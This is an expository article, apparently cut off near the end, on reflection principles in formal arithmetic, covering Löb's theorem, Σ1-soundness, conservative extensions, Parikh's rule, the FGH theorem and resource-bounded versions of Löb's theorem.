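# Formal systems that vouch for their own proofs: soundness, indexed hierarchies and conservativity

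## Formal systems, proof predicates, soundness and conservativity

In mathematical logic, a reflection principle is a statement to the effect that whatever a given formal system proves is true. Such principles give exact form to a question about self-trust: may a reasoner who trusts every proof it has checked also adopt the general principle that whatever it can prove is true? (Set theorists use the same name for a different matter, namely axioms on which any statement true of the whole universe of sets is already true in some smaller part of it.)

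A mathematician who accepts the axioms and rules of arithmetic has no reason to doubt any particular theorem she sees proved, but the general principle that whatever is provable is true goes further. It also covers proofs that nobody has found and proofs that may not exist. Mathematicians generally take all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers, to be true. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Peano arithmetic proves "if B is provable, then B" only for those sentences B that it already proves (this is Löb's theorem). Adding such a principle to a system may make it contradictory, or may leave it consistent but able to prove falsehoods. It may also add no new theorems in the system's old vocabulary.

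### Formal theories and Peano arithmetic

A formal theory has an exact language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. A computer program must be able to list the axioms. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so checking a proof is mechanical. T ⊢ φ means that the formula φ has a proof in the theory T, and φ is then a theorem of T.

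Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual example. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number after", addition, multiplication and equality, together with the logical vocabulary: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ↔ (if and only if), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists). Seven axioms govern the arithmetical symbols, and by themselves they form a weak theory that goes by the name of Robinson arithmetic. PA adds induction. For every formula φ(x) it has the axiom

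φ(0) ∧ ∀x(φ(x) → φ(x+1)) → ∀x φ(x).

This makes infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise each of them by its shape.

Below, T stands for any formal theory with computably listable axioms and enough arithmetic. How much arithmetic is enough depends on the theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Robinson arithmetic suffices for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, while the standard proofs of the second need a theory between Robinson arithmetic and PA in strength. Set theories also qualify, because arithmetic can be translated into them.

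### Proofs as numbers

The formulas of PA are about numbers. To express facts about proofs in PA, Kurt Gödel gave every formula a code number in 1931. One simple scheme assigns a number to each symbol and uses these numbers as exponents of successive primes. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 2, then the formula 0 = 0 has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code in the same way. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ.

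Checking a proof thereby becomes a calculation. There is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(p, φ) that is true exactly when p codes a proof of φ in T (strictly, its second argument is ⌜φ⌝). For any particular p and φ the calculation ends, and T proves Prf_T(p, φ) if it is true and its negation if it is false. The proof predicate □_T φ abbreviates ∃p Prf_T(p, φ), "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Logicians call a sentence of this form, which asserts that some number has a checkable property, a Σ1 sentence.

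If φ has a proof in T, then T proves Prf_T(n, φ), where n is the code of that proof, and therefore proves □_T φ. If φ has no proof, T can refute each of Prf_T(0, φ), Prf_T(1, φ) and so on, but it may be unable to prove ¬□_T φ, which is a claim about all numbers at once. The consistency statement Con(T), defined as ¬□_T(0 = 1), is a claim of this kind.

### The diagonal lemma and the derivability conditions

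Once formulas have codes, a sentence can refer to its own code. The diagonal lemma makes this precise: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* sets out in full, substitutes a formula's own code into it. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting the number x into the formula with code x has property A". B(x) has some code k. Let D be B(k), which means "the result of putting k into the formula with code k has property A". The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D. So D holds if and only if D's code has property A, and the substitution can be verified by calculation in T. The lemma gives only this equivalence. D and A(⌜D⌝) are different sentences with the same truth value, and saying that a sentence "asserts"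 something about itself is convenient shorthand.

What follows relies mainly on three facts about □_T. Their numbering varies in the literature. The order here follows *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi 2019), which credits D1 and D2 to David Hilbert and Paul Bernays and D3 to Martin Löb. The subscript T is omitted where this causes no confusion.

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. The proof of φ has a code, and T can check that code by calculation.
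- D2: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Given a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ, one writes them one after the other and adds ψ as a last line.
- D3: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is D1's reason carried out inside T: T proves that every true Σ1 sentence is provable in T, and □φ is a Σ1 sentence.

These tools give a short proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent T does not prove Con(T). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If T proved G, it would prove □G by D1 and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent T does not prove G. This argument can also be carried out inside T. By D3, □G implies □□G. By D1 and D2, applied to the implication G → ¬□G, □G also implies □¬□G. If □G and its negation are both provable, so is 0 = 1, and hence T ⊢ □G → □(0 = 1). By contraposition, T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G, and ¬□G is equivalent to G in T. If T proved Con(T), it would therefore prove G,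 which a consistent T does not.

This argument assumes nothing about □ except the three conditions. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) uses this to prove incompleteness theorems for another reading of □φ, "φ is true in every model of a certain kind", where a model is a structure in which given axioms hold.

The theorem can fail for a predicate that does not meet these conditions. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 variant counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent T, Rosser's predicate and □ hold of exactly the same sentences, but T proves the consistency statement built from Rosser's predicate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The theorem therefore depends on how provability is expressed in T, not only on which sentences are provable. Kurahashi finds that the wording of the consistency statement also matters.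 D1 to D3 are enough to make "0 ≠ 0 has no proof" unprovable, but not Gödel's own wording, "some formula has no proof".

### From consistency to soundness

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if every theorem is true of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The standard example of a theory that is consistent but not sound is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with an added axiom denying PA's consistency.

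The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. If it were inconsistent, PA would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA), and by the second incompleteness theorem PA would be inconsistent. The added axiom is still false, because it means that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1, and no number does.

The false axiom ¬Con(PA) never produces a contradiction because the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) doesn't specify which number codes a proof of 0 = 1. For each numeral, the theory proves that it does not code such a proof, but it also proves that some number does. Any model of the theory must therefore contain elements greater than all the ordinary numbers, and one of these satisfies the formula for coding the proof. A program that searches all PA-proofs for a proof of 0 = 1 runs forever, yet the theory proves that it halts. The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since every PA-proof is also a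 proof in PA + ¬Con(PA). Someone reasoning in this theory could check every inference in every proof and never find a mistake, so consistency is a poor reason to accept the general principle that whatever one proves is true.

Σ1-soundness and ω-consistency lie between consistency and soundness in strength. A theory is Σ1-sound if every Σ1 sentence it proves is true. It is ω-consistent if there is no formula A(x) for which it proves ∃x A(x) and also proves ¬A(0), ¬A(1), ¬A(2) and so on. PA + ¬Con(PA) has neither property.

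For theories in the language of arithmetic, soundness implies ω-consistency, ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness, and Σ1-soundness implies consistency. A sound theory cannot prove ∃x A(x) along with ¬A(0), ¬A(1) and so on for every number, because these sentences cannot all be true. If a theory proves a false Σ1 sentence ∃x A(x), then each ¬A(n) is true and the theory can prove it by calculation, so the theory is ω-inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences.

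None of these implications reverses. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but not Σ1-sound. A theory can also be Σ1-sound but ω-inconsistent. One example is a fragment of PA with induction only for formulas up to a certain complexity, plus the negation of an induction axiom for a formula φ just above that complexity. This theory proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each from the one before, but also proves that φ fails for some number. Salehi (2022), in *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption*, shows that soundness for sentences of a fixed complexity, however high, does not guarantee ω-consistency.

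Salehi also sets out Georg Kreisel's 1955 example of a theory that is ω-consistent but unsound. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence κ equivalent to "PA + κ is ω-inconsistent". κ has the form "there is an x such that for every y there is a z …", and adding a true sentence of that form to an ω-consistent theory keeps it ω-consistent. So if κ were true, PA + κ would be ω-consistent, which would make κ false. Hence κ is false, so PA + κ is ω-consistent but unsound.

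Gödel worked with ω-consistency because many philosophers and logicians around 1930 regarded truth as a suspect notion. *On a Question of Hamkins'* (2025) argues that Σ1-soundness is the better condition, since it is more general and arithmetic can define truth for Σ1 sentences. It is also the form of soundness that matters most directly to anyone who relies on claims of provability. Since □_T φ is a Σ1 sentence, a Σ1-sound T that proves □_T φ also proves φ.

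No single sentence in the language of T can express full soundness, because that would require a truth predicate, and Alfred Tarski showed that T cannot define one for its own language. Logicians instead use the reflection schema, which has one axiom □_T φ → φ for each sentence φ. In *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, Kogure and Kurahashi (2023) treat the schema restricted to a class of sentences, such as the Σ1 sentences, as the formal version of soundness for that class. The instance where φ is 0 = 1 yields Con(T), so no consistent T proves the whole schema.

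Lajevardi and Salehi (2023), in *Soundness does not come for free (if at all)*, describe the soundness of PA as closer to an article of faith than to a thesis supported by argument. That may be too severe, since the axioms are plainly meant to describe the natural numbers, but any proof that PA is sound must assume principles at least as open to doubt as PA's own.

### Conservative extensions

Suppose we add new vocabulary to T, along with axioms governing it. The resulting theory is a conservative extension of T if every theorem it proves in the old language is already a theorem of T. Such an extension may allow shorter proofs or express new things, but it decides no sentence of the old language that T leaves undecided. Since 0 = 1 belongs to the old language, a conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent. Likewise, a conservative extension of PA proves no false arithmetical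 sentence unless PA does.

There are two standard ways to prove conservativity, and a simple example illustrates both. PA proves that there is a prime greater than 100. We extend PA with a new constant c and the axiom "c is a prime greater than 100".

One way to prove conservativity is to expand every model of the old theory to a model of the new one. PA proves that there is a prime greater than 100, so every model of PA has an element that is one. Let c name such an element and leave the rest of the model unchanged, so that the new axiom holds. If the larger theory proves a sentence ψ that does not contain c, then ψ holds in the expanded model and therefore in the original. So ψ holds in every model of PA, and PA proves ψ by Gödel's completeness theorem (a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models).

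The other way is to translate every new proof into an old one. If we replace c throughout a proof of ψ in the larger theory with a variable y not already in the proof, we get a PA-proof that if y is a prime greater than 100, then ψ. Since y does not occur in ψ, PA proves that if there is any prime greater than 100, then ψ. PA also proves that there is such a prime, so it proves ψ. This method produces an actual PA-proof, whereas the argument from models shows only that one exists.

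Translation is even simpler for a defined symbol. If we add to PA a predicate Even(x) with the axiom Even(x) ↔ ∃y(x = y + y), we translate by replacing Even(x) with its definition wherever it occurs. The axiom becomes a tautology of the form A ↔ A, and any induction axiom containing "Even" becomes an induction axiom of PA.

A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true, while an extension of a theory is conservative if it proves no new statements in the original theory's language. An extension can have either property without the other. If PA is sound, PA + Con(PA) is also sound, because Con(PA) is then true, but it is not conservative over PA, which does not prove Con(PA). Adding the constant c for a large prime to PA + ¬Con(PA) gives a conservative extension of that theory, but the extension is unsound because it still proves the false statement ¬Con(PA).

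A conservative extension of a sound theory can still be ω-inconsistent in its new vocabulary. Suppose we add to PA a constant c with the infinitely many axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on. Any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, so we can replace c in that proof by a number larger than all those they mention, and PA then proves the resulting statements. The extension is therefore conservative over PA. But it is ω-inconsistent, because it proves that something equals c and refutes this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on. Since no natural number can be the value of c, the standard model of PA does not expand to a model of the extension. We can therefore prove conservativity here by translating proofs, but not by expanding every model of PA.

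## Why no consistent system can assert that all its own proofs are true

The obvious way to make a system vouch for its own proofs is to add the principle to its axioms. Given a theory T, let T* be T together with the axiom □_T* φ → φ for every sentence φ. This definition looks circular, because the new axioms mention provability in T*, the theory to which they belong. A version of the diagonal lemma for formulas with a free variable removes the difficulty. It gives a formula P(x) for which T proves

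P(x) ↔ "the sentence with code x has a proof from the axioms of T and the axioms P(⌜φ⌝) → φ".

The theory T* consists of T plus every sentence of the form P(⌜φ⌝) → φ, where P is □_T*, the proof predicate of T* itself. A program can recognise these added sentences by their shape, so T* is an ordinary formal theory.

T* is inconsistent for every choice of T. Take a sentence G with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□_T* G, as in the proof of Gödel's theorem. One of the new axioms is □_T* G → G, and G implies ¬□_T* G, so □_T* G implies its own negation. T* therefore proves ¬□_T* G, and by the equivalence it proves G. Then, by D1, T* also proves □_T* G, which contradicts ¬□_T* G.

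The argument uses one new axiom and only one of the derivability conditions, D1. T* proves 0 = 1 however trustworthy T is, even if T is PA. Because T* proves everything, □_T*(0 = 1) is true, so the axiom □_T*(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is false.

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, discusses a more modest proposal by Stephen Kleene, which is to add to T the single sentence "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from T together with this sentence". The resulting theory proves its own consistency, so if T contains PA, the resulting theory is inconsistent too, by Gödel's second theorem. Willard notes that adding the sentence also produces an inconsistent theory for many T much weaker than PA.

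### Löb's theorem

A theory that cannot prove every instance of □φ → φ may still prove some of them. By Löb's theorem, it proves only those instances for which it also proves φ: if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. H is provable, although nothing obvious rules out its being false and unprovable. T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

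For the proof, suppose that T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". T proves each of the following lines:

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. L → (□L → φ), from line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □φ, from lines 4, 5 and 6.
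8. □φ → φ, by assumption.
9. □L → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The proof first uses the assumption at line 8. The lines before it show that, for any φ, if L is provable, so is φ. Line 8 adds that if φ is provable, then φ holds, and L follows as a theorem.

Models give another proof of the result. Suppose that T does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent, and by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency. So T + ¬φ has a model in which "T + ¬φ is inconsistent" holds, which is equivalent to □_T φ. In that model □_T φ is true and φ is false, so T does not prove □_T φ → φ. Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* explains the failure similarly, noting that the number that "codes a proof" of φ may be non-standard and so code no proof that anyone could write down.

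Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it proves the conjecture itself, even though this conditional seems trivial.

T can formalize the proof of Löb's theorem, so it proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that every law of provability that PA proves and that uses only □ and propositional connectives follows from this formula, D2, propositional logic and the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ.

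### The cost in new theorems

The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves ⊥. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

Suppose U extends a consistent theory T and proves the reflection schema □_T φ → φ, which expresses T's soundness, for every sentence φ of T's language. U may have new vocabulary, such as a truth predicate. The instance where φ is ⊥ is equivalent to Con(T), so U proves Con(T). Con(T) is a sentence about numbers in T's own language, but T does not prove it, so U is not a conservative extension of T.

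If T does not prove φ, then by Löb's theorem it does not prove □_T φ → φ either, so adding even this single instance gives T a new theorem. T already proves the instances for sentences it proves, so adding those gives no new theorems.

The whole schema proves more than Con(T). One of its instances is □_T ¬Con(T) → ¬Con(T). Together with Con(T), which the schema also proves, this instance implies that T does not prove ¬Con(T), so T + Con(T) is consistent. Kogure and Kurahashi start from Lev Beklemishev's theorem that if the full schema proves a Σ1 sentence or the negation of one, then the schema restricted to Σ1 sentences proves it too. Consistency statements are negations of Σ1 sentences, so the restricted schema, which expresses the Σ1-soundness of T, proves every consistency statement that the full schema proves.

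Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a practical consequence of lacking this principle. Suppose a machine reasons in a system S and may act once it has established a certain sentence. If it learns that another machine has proved the sentence in S, it cannot infer that the sentence is true, and apparently has to fetch the proof and check it line by line. The proof might be astronomically long even though a short argument shows that it exists.

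### What PA can say about its own parts

A theory T can still prove □φ → φ for any φ that it proves, because anything implies a theorem. Less trivially, PA also proves the consistency of each of its finite sub-theories. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) calls theories with this property reflexive, and credits Andrzej Mostowski with proving that PA and every consistent extension of PA in the same language are reflexive.

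PA can prove that any given finite set of its axioms is consistent, roughly as follows. The formulas in the set only reach some level of complexity. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. PA also proves that any proof of 0 = 1 from the set can be rewritten so that every line stays below a fixed complexity. It then shows by induction that every line of the rewritten proof is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, there is no proof of it from the set.

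Each larger set of axioms may need a more complex definition of truth, and so a new proof. Let PA_n be the theory with the first n axioms of PA. PA proves Con(PA_0), Con(PA_1), Con(PA_2) and so on, but it does not prove "for every n, Con(PA_n)". If it did, it would prove Con(PA), because any proof of 0 = 1 uses finitely many axioms. (It also follows that no finite set of axioms is equivalent to PA. Otherwise PA would be one of its own finite parts and would prove its own consistency.)

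PA even proves "for every n, PA proves Con(PA_n)". Getting from there to "for every n, Con(PA_n)" requires inferring that these sentences are true because PA proves them, which is an application of reflection. *Characterizations of interpretability in bounded arithmetic* (2016) remarks that a reflexive theory need not have any reflection principles.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes how much this gap matters. It argues that a schema represents the consistency of PA more faithfully than the single sentence Con(PA) does. For each number n, the schema has a sentence stating that n does not code a proof of a contradiction. PA already proves each of these sentences, so adding the schema to PA yields no new theorems.

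This schema is a very weak form of self-trust, though, because any consistent theory proves all the instances about its own proofs by calculation. Even PA + ¬Con(PA) does so, although it also proves that it is inconsistent. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) requires more. A single simple program must take any finite set of the theory's axioms and output a proof, in the theory, that the set is consistent. Given an alleged proof of a contradiction, one can then prove that the axioms it uses are consistent. This is an improvement on inspecting the alleged proof and finding that it fails, but it does not establish that the whole theory is consistent. Mostowski's result covers PA + ¬Con(PA), so that theory proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, even though it also proves that the full set is inconsistent.

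### Other definitions of provability

Löb's theorem assumes D1, D2 and D3, and some proof predicates lack one of them. One such predicate is Rosser's, which disregards a proof if a smaller number codes a proof of the negation. A consistent T can prove the consistency statement built from this predicate. Because T proves 0 ≠ 1, some number m codes a proof of it. A proof of 0 = 1 could then count only if its code were at most m, and T can check those numbers one by one.

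By Löb's theorem, a Rosser predicate must violate D2 or D3. Kurahashi (2019) surveys the possibilities in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*. Depending on how the proofs are numbered, a Rosser predicate can satisfy only D2, only D3, or neither. If D2 fails, T cannot always prove that the "provable" sentences are closed under modus ponens (inferring ψ from φ and φ → ψ).

Mostowski found an even simpler example, which Kurahashi also describes. In it, φ counts as "provable" if some number codes a proof of φ and does not code a proof of 0 ≠ 0. This definition excludes only the sentence 0 ≠ 0, so PA immediately proves that 0 ≠ 0 is not "provable". D1 and D3 hold, but D2 fails.

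Solomon Feferman instead changed the description of the axioms. One way to do this for PA is to count an axiom only if the axioms up to and including it are consistent. PA proves each of its finite parts consistent, so for every particular axiom it proves that the axiom counts. It also proves that the axioms that count are consistent together, since a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. Feferman's predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3, because "φ is provable" is no longer a Σ1 sentence.

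These consistency proofs are weak evidence that a theory is reliable. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it is consistent in Rosser's sense but also that it is inconsistent in the ordinary sense.

The altered predicates do not permit full self-trust either. The argument against T* used only the diagonal lemma and D1, and all of these predicates satisfy D1. If A satisfies D1, a consistent T cannot prove every instance of the schema A⌜φ⌝ → φ. Adding the schema to T as axioms is not conservative. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R equivalent to ¬A⌜R⌝. The axiom A⌜R⌝ → R yields R, just as the corresponding axiom yielded G in T*, but a consistent T does not prove R.

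However, the new theorems need not include Con(T). Kogure and Kurahashi report that the schema is as strong as ordinary reflection for some Rosser predicates, but that for others T plus the schema does not prove Con(T). The schema is as strong as ordinary reflection exactly when T plus the schema proves Con(T).

### Arithmetics that prove their own consistency

Another way to avoid this limit is to weaken the arithmetic. Dan Willard calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. His systems contain a version of Kleene's self-referring axiom, and they avoid the usual contradiction because they do not prove that any two numbers have a product.

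These systems can still express multiplication with a formula Mult(x, y, z), which means that x times y is z, and they prove many facts about it. With suitable translations, they prove every theorem of PA of the form "all numbers have this checkable property". But they do not prove that for all x and y there is a z with Mult(x, y, z). The usual proof of incompleteness builds codes of long proofs from codes of shorter ones, and a theory that does not prove that large products exist cannot prove that all the required codes exist.

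Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, maps which assumptions go with which kind of self-consistency. The result depends on the method of proof. Ordinary proofs may use modus ponens. A semantic tableau is a systematic attempt to build a counterexample and lacks this rule, so one cannot prove a lemma and then reason from it.

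| Operations that always have a value, according to the axioms | What systems can prove about themselves |
|---|---|
| None, not even "the next number" | Some systems prove that their ordinary proofs are consistent |
| The next number | No natural system proves that its ordinary proofs are consistent |
| The next number and addition | Some systems prove that their tableau proofs are consistent |
| The next number, addition and multiplication | No natural system proves that its tableau proofs are consistent |

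Work by Pavel Pudlák and Solovay, among others, shows that a system that vouches for its ordinary proofs cannot include even the axiom that every number has a successor.

Willard's systems prove a weakened reflection principle. In the 2001 paper he calls a number tangible if it is not unusually large, for instance if it is less than v − 1 for some number v. Under the principle, if ψ is provable, then ψ holds when its "for all" quantifiers range only up to a tangible number. For Σ1 sentences, which have no unbounded "for all", this gives the full □ψ → ψ. But Willard also proves a variant of Löb's theorem which shows that no consistent system of this kind, even one without the successor axiom, proves □ψ → ψ for all sentences of the form "every number has this checkable property".

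Willard calls the systems awkward. A mathematician working in one cannot assume that any two numbers have a product, and so gives up a good deal of ordinary arithmetic. The system's proof of its own consistency is also not independent evidence, since it relies on an axiom that asserts that consistency. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's proof, carried out outside the system, that the system is consistent.

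### Provers with limited resources

Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length, but real provers have limited time and memory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematics of AI systems, reports that some readers therefore doubted whether earlier results on programs that reason about one another's proofs would hold for finite computation.

Let □_n φ mean that φ has a proof of at most n characters. For any fixed n, T proves □_n φ → φ for every φ. If φ has a proof that short, T proves φ, and the implication follows. If φ has no such proof, T can prove this by checking every text of up to n characters, and the implication again follows. The number of texts to check grows exponentially with n, so a prover restricted to n characters could not write out the search that justifies trusting its own proofs of up to that length.

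Critch (2016) showed that a general argument for bounded trust, in place of this search, brings Löb's theorem back. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. Suppose that T proves, for all sufficiently large k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

If f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, then T proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k. The required growth rate depends on how much longer it takes to prove that a proof is valid than to write the proof.

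The argument follows the twelve lines above but counts characters at each step. The sentence L now depends on k, and the derivability conditions track proof lengths. Under D2, a proof of φ → ψ with a characters and a proof of φ with b characters give a proof of ψ with little more than a + b characters. Line 10 becomes one fixed proof that L(k) holds for every large k. Inserting the numeral for a particular k, which has about log k digits, gives a proof of L(k). For large k this proof fits within the limit, so line 11 holds. The logarithm in the theorem comes from the length of the numeral, and the theorem does not cover small k because this step needs k to be large.

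Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion*, says the result applies to theorem provers and formal verification software. A verifier with a fixed memory limit may still check any proof that fits. But if it is consistent, it cannot have a general proof that its bounded proofs of a family of statements p(k) are always right, unless it can already prove p(k) for all large k.

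## Self-trust as a rule of inference

A system that cannot consistently assert □φ → φ for every φ might instead use a rule that lets it infer φ once it has proved □φ. The rule applies only when □φ is a theorem, while the implication can also be used when □φ is merely an assumption. D1 is also a rule of this kind. It allows the step from a theorem φ to □φ, although T does not in general prove φ → □φ.

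The proof of Löb's theorem depends on this extra use of the implication. Line 9 combines □L → □φ with □φ → φ to get □L → φ. The rule does not permit that step, because at that point □φ follows only from the assumption □L and is not a theorem.

Weaver describes a case, due to Cameron Freer, in which the restriction seems unreasonable. A machine might prove φ ∨ □φ, where ∨ means "or". If its proofs are trustworthy, φ holds either way, but the rule does not apply because the machine has not proved □φ. Relaxing the rule to allow the inference from φ ∨ □φ to φ would yield Gödel's sentence G, which a consistent T does not prove. This is because G is equivalent to ¬□G, so T proves G ∨ □G by propositional logic alone.

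Even the unrelaxed rule has several versions. Its effect on T depends on which theory the box refers to and whether φ may contain a variable.

### Parikh's rule

Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) introduced the simplest version of the rule, which allows one to infer φ from □_T φ. Here φ is a sentence and □_T is the proof predicate of the original theory T, so it covers only proofs that do not use the rule.

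If T is Σ1-sound, Parikh's rule adds no theorems. In any derivation that uses the rule, the part before the first use is an ordinary T-proof of some sentence □_T φ. This sentence is Σ1, so it is true, which means that φ has a proof in T. Replacing the first use of the rule with that proof, and then each later use in the same way, gives a T-proof of the same conclusion.

With the rule that infers φ from □_T φ, a sentence φ is derivable if and only if T proves φ with some finite number of boxes (□_T) in front, possibly none. If T proves the boxed sentence, each use of the rule removes one box. The converse follows by induction on the length of the derivation. When a step applies modus ponens, D1 adds boxes to the premises until both have the same number, and D2 then gives the conclusion with that many boxes. When a step uses the rule to pass from □_T φ to φ, T proves □_T φ with some number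 of boxes in front, which is φ with one more box. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, use the boxed form to define what they call fast provability.

The rule makes T inconsistent exactly when T proves □_T ⊥, □_T □_T ⊥, or ⊥ preceded by more boxes. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so one use of the rule gives ⊥. PA + □_PA □_PA ⊥ does not prove its own inconsistency if PA is sound, but it does prove that its inconsistency is provable in it, so two uses of the rule give ⊥. *Some observations on the FGH theorem* (Kurahashi 2021) defines the height of T as the smallest number of boxes for which T proves such a sentence.

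Some theories prove false Σ1 sentences and still have no finite height. Let S be PA with the additional axioms ¬□_PA ⊥, ¬□_PA □_PA ⊥ and so on. If PA is sound, S is sound too, so ¬Con(S) is a false Σ1 sentence. Yet PA + ¬Con(S) remains consistent under Parikh's rule. If the rule produced a contradiction, PA with one of these additional axioms would prove Con(S), so S would prove its own consistency.

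### Why closure under the rule requires Σ1-soundness

Even where Parikh's rule leaves a Σ1-unsound theory consistent, it adds theorems. In other words, a consistent theory that is closed under the rule for its own proof predicate must be Σ1-sound. This follows from the Friedman–Goldfarb–Harrington theorem, or FGH theorem, which Kurahashi states for every consistent T that extends PA and has computably listable axioms. For each Σ1 sentence σ there is a sentence φ such that

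PA + Con(T) ⊢ σ ↔ □_T φ.

If T is consistent, every claim that some number has a checkable property is equivalent to a claim that T proves a certain sentence.

To construct φ, write σ as "some number is a witness", where a calculation can check whether a given number is a witness. The diagonal lemma gives a φ equivalent to "σ has a witness, and no smaller number codes a T-proof of φ". Assume T is consistent.

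- Suppose σ has a witness. If no smaller number codes a proof of φ, then φ is a true Σ1 sentence and T proves it. If a smaller number does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ anyway.
- Suppose T proves φ, by a proof with code p, but σ has no witness. T can check that p codes this proof and that no number up to p is a witness. Any witness would therefore have to be larger than p, so T refutes φ. Since T also proves φ, it is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption.

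Let T be consistent and closed under Parikh's rule, and suppose that T proves σ. Then T also proves □_T φ, by cases on Con(T). If Con(T) holds, □_T φ follows from σ by the equivalence, and if Con(T) fails, T proves everything, including φ. By closure under the rule, T proves φ. So □_T φ is true, and since T is consistent, σ is also true.

The theorem is named after Harvey Friedman, Warren Goldfarb and Leo Harrington, who found the argument independently, but according to *On a Question of Hamkins'*, John Shepherdson found it first, in a 1961 paper. It holds over theories much weaker than PA. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) states it over elementary arithmetic, a weak theory with exponentiation, and *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked version over the fragment of PA with induction only for Σ1 formulas.

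Parikh's rule therefore adds no theorems to a consistent extension of PA exactly when that extension is Σ1-sound. Consistency alone does not guarantee this, though the extension need not be fully sound.

But T cannot prove this about itself. Suppose T proved that the rule introduces no new contradiction. Then T would prove □_T □_T ⊥ → □_T ⊥, because the rule derives ⊥ once T proves □_T ⊥. Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence □_T ⊥, would give T ⊢ □_T ⊥, but a Σ1-sound T does not prove its own inconsistency. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) states that ordinary provability in PA coincides with provability using Parikh's rule, but that PA does not prove this. Anyone who adopts the rule for PA must therefore assume the Σ1-soundness of PA from outside PA.

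### Shorter proofs of old theorems

A rule that adds no theorems can still be useful, because □_T φ may have a far shorter proof than φ. Parikh showed, as Buss describes in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, that for any primitive recursive function f (such as an exponential or a tower of exponentials), PA has a theorem φ whose shortest proof has length at least f(n), where n is the length of the shortest proof of □_PA φ. Parikh extended the result to sentences with several boxes.

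Rob Arthan asked whether reflection rules could in theory speed up proofs, since the proof assistant Nuprl has a rule for inferring P from a theorem stating that P is provable. Solovay's *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up* (2007) answers him with a short example. Let J(0) = 0 and J(n+1) = 2^J(n). The values begin 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, and J(6) has 19,729 digits. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence Φ that amounts to "no number below J(1000) codes a PA-proof of this sentence".

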